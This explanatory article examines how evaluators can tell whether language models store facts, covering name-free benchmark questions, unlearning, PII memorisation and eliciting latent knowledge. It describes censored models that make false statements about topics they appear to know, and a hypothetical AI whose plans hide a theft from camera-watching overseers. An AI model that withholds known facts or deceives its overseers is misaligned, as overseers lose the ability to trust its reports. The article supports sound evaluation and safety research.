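*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests the third premise by removing the most useful cue in a question, the name of its subject. Its facts about technology figures, tennis players and actors come from a January 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and four options, one of which describes the same person. For example, if the question says that the subject founded Blue Origin, the correct option is the one about founding Amazon. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and a similar era and level of fame, which makes them harder to eliminate. A second version of each question replaces "the subject" with the person's name.

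The table shows accuracy with the name, then without it, for three of the five models.

| People | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous technology figures | 74.5% → 62.0% | 97.6% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 96.1% |
| Little-known technology figures | 56.7% → 56.7% | 89.1% → 76.6% | 91.6% → 80.7% |
| Famous tennis players | 58.0% → 47.8% | 93.4% → 87.3% | 93.4% → 88.1% |
| Little-known tennis players | 56.6% → 53.6% | 85.1% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 79.1% |
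| Famous actors | 54.1% → 44.0% | 96.8% → 95.4% | 99.1% → 98.5% |
| Little-known actors | 40.3% → 41.0% | 77.6% → 56.9% | 78.4% → 61.7% |

Maharjan and Liu emphasise drops of more than 20 points, but only two of their 30 comparisons show one. These are the comparisons for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on little-known actors. Still, if GPT-5.4 guesses at random among the four options whenever it does not know, it knew the answers to about 70% of the questions about these actors when given the name and 43% when not. An evaluator who used only the version without names would seriously underestimate what the model can recall about these people.

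However, the two versions do not require the same stored facts. Without the name, the model has to identify the person from the description, which is a reverse question, and then recall the second fact about them. It may fail because it never stored the link from the description to the name. A name can also make guessing easier, for example by suggesting which country's films an actor appeared in. Adding only the person's nationality to the question would show how much of the benefit comes from such hints.

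Models that reason can supply the missing name themselves. Maharjan and Liu repeated 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly, this time telling it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 63%. Accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat on any second attempt, because they had chosen questions the model got right the first time.

### Facts that training was meant to remove

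Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove private or dangerous information from a model. Evaluators often check the result by asking the model about the subject by name. If it can't answer, they may conclude that the information is gone.

Maharjan and Liu used three unlearning methods to make Qwen3-8B forget Elon Musk. They then asked questions that did not name him, choosing ones the original model had answered correctly by identifying him. The retrained models still answered 58% to 69% correctly and named Musk in about nine out of ten reasoning traces. A model that can name Musk from a description has not lost everything it stored about him.

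The experiment is weaker evidence that the models had knowledge that direct questions failed to reveal. Two of the methods barely changed the overlap between the model's direct answers and the correct wording, which fell from 0.31 to 0.27 and 0.28. The third method reduced it to 0.11, but had a similar effect on answers about people the model was supposed to remember. The probability of the correct answers did fall sharply for Musk, but it also fell, by a smaller amount, for other people. On questions without names, the retrained models were only 5 to 18 points less accurate about Musk than about similar people. The training may have caused more general damage than targeted forgetting.

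After Qwen3-8B was trained to forget little-known people, it also answered 60% to 90% of such questions about them without writing their names. These figures probably come from very few questions, since the benchmark averages 8 to 11 per little-known person.

Other research also distinguishes failing to produce a fact from no longer storing it. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, so some methods aim only to stop a model from producing the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning mainly suppresses the usual form of an answer and leaves the fact largely intact. Facts that seem removed can therefore become retrievable again after exposure to related material. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) explains this with a theory of human memory in which forgetting can result from weaker activation or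 lost connections to related concepts. However, if the related material could have taught the model the fact or made it easy to guess, the fact's return does not show that the model still stored it.

### Correct answers that come from the cue

Conversely, a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that a model has stored the fact. In privacy research, for example, a model that completes someone's email address after seeing their name may have memorised the address, or it may have built it from the name using a common format.

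To separate these explanations, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models with 560 million to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could check which addresses and phone numbers it contained. They gave each model a person's name, sometimes with one other contact detail, and asked for the missing detail.

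They also measured how much of the answer the prompt revealed. For each part of an email address, they found the longest run of characters that also appeared in the prompt. Suppose Ruth Calloway's Gmail address uses her full name without a space, and the prompt is "The email of Ruth Calloway is". All 12 characters of the name appear in the prompt. So do four of the five in "gmail", because the prompt contains the word "email". The overlap is (12 + 4) ÷ (12 + 5) = 0.94.

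The models produced the right email address for 0.04% to 0.06% of prompts, and the right phone number for less than 0.01%. Prompts that produced a correct email address had an average overlap of about 0.8, compared with 0.36 for all prompts in the main test, and no prompt with an overlap below 0.36 succeeded. About 80% of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses. Luo and colleagues found that the digits of the few correct phone numbers already appeared in the email address in the prompt.

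A model can memorise an address that is also easy to guess, so high overlap does not prove that it guessed. A better control tested the models on contact details from 16,826 examples outside the training text. At each level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often on these as on details they had trained on. Most of the correct answers therefore probably came from the cue, so counting them as memories would have exaggerated the privacy risk.

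Luo and colleagues also conclude that memorisation of personal data is rare, which risks the first error. They tested fairly small models and took one greedy answer per prompt. When they asked the largest model to list phone numbers without naming anyone, it produced 2,074 that they counted as real, none of which the cued prompts had recovered. These were only 0.28% of the numbers generated, so some may have matched real numbers by chance, but the cued prompts missed any that the model had memorised.

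### Three reasons for silence

A model that does not name Ruth Calloway, whether it gives a wrong name or declines to answer, may be silent for one of three reasons:

- **The fact is not stored.** This is an encoding failure.
- **The fact is stored but not retrieved.** This is the usual kind of recall failure.
- **The fact is retrieved but not said.** The network has found the name, but something such as its training leads it to write something else.

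Models trained to avoid political subjects may provide real examples of the third. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often make false statements about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. When asked to judge their own responses, the models detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model, so they evidently store much of the relevant information. However, a model that recognises a falsehood afterwards may not have retrieved the truth while writing it.

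A related fact in the prompt can help a model retrieve a stored fact it had failed to find, but not one it has already found and is withholding. A correct answer after the cue may therefore mean only that the cue made the model more likely to answer, and a model that still doesn't answer may still be withholding the fact. This makes cued recall useful evidence about failed retrieval but weak evidence about withholding.

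### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI safety research related to the third reason. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking, so the term covers more than facts stored during training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show it still in place. To predict that footage, the system would have to represent the tampering somehow, but people watching the footage would not know about it.

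The obvious remedy is to train the system on questions whose answers people can check. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of system that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match as long as people judge correctly. If the footage hides a theft, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

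Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable one, whether or not it is correct. Their theorem covers training that does not favour one fully capable system over another. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out methods that select systems by their internal workings. It also assumes that systems make optimal use of what they know, which excludes recall failures, so a cue that helps a model remember a fact does not address the problem in the theorem.

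Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for knowledge inside the network without using labelled answers. They wrote each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p and q, training minimises:

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

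The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers. The researchers also put questions with wrong answers before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but one model's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A misleading prompt can therefore change a model's answers without removing the signal that a probe detects.

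Requiring a probe's answers to be confident and consistent does not solve the problem of the human simulator. A person's beliefs about a yes-or-no question can also be confident and consistent, so the probe could meet both requirements by reading what a person would believe. Several of the test datasets also had questions about text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive, so they did not test recall of stored facts.

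### What an evaluator can report

The number of direct questions a model answers correctly, minus the expected number of lucky guesses, gives a lower bound on how many facts it stores. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the evaluator expects 20 of those answers to be guesses. The model then stores at least about 580 of the facts. If it answers another 100 questions correctly when given cues, and 30 of those answers are probably guesses, the lower bound rises to about 650, though the model may still store any of the other 350 facts.

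The total number of facts a model answers correctly after cueing is an upper bound on what it stores only if the model would recall each stored fact with at least one of the cues. Answer leakage invalidates a lower bound by adding facts the model does not store to the count, but it cannot make an upper bound too low.

To estimate how many stored facts their cues miss, evaluators could train a copy of the model on invented facts, find the ones it fails to state when asked directly, and count how many of those the cues recover. If the cues recover 80% of them, 70 genuine recoveries in the main test would suggest about 88 recall failures in total. The estimate assumes that cues work as well on recently learned, invented facts as on other facts. It would also miss facts that the model withholds.

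Internal measurements could add evidence, but they need calibration too. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) measured how hidden states changed when a question identified its subject. In ten models, the changes were more alike for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about invented authors. But questions about several authors might produce more varied changes than questions about one fictional world, even if the model knew every author. Peleg and colleagues note that the ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the subject, but training one is usually too expensive.

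An evaluator who finds no cue that works can report that the model did not produce the fact, and should list the prompts, the number of attempts and any refusals. These results do not establish that the fact is absent from the model. This distinction matters most when a developer claims to have removed dangerous information, because a single prompt that elicits the information without containing it would disprove the claim.
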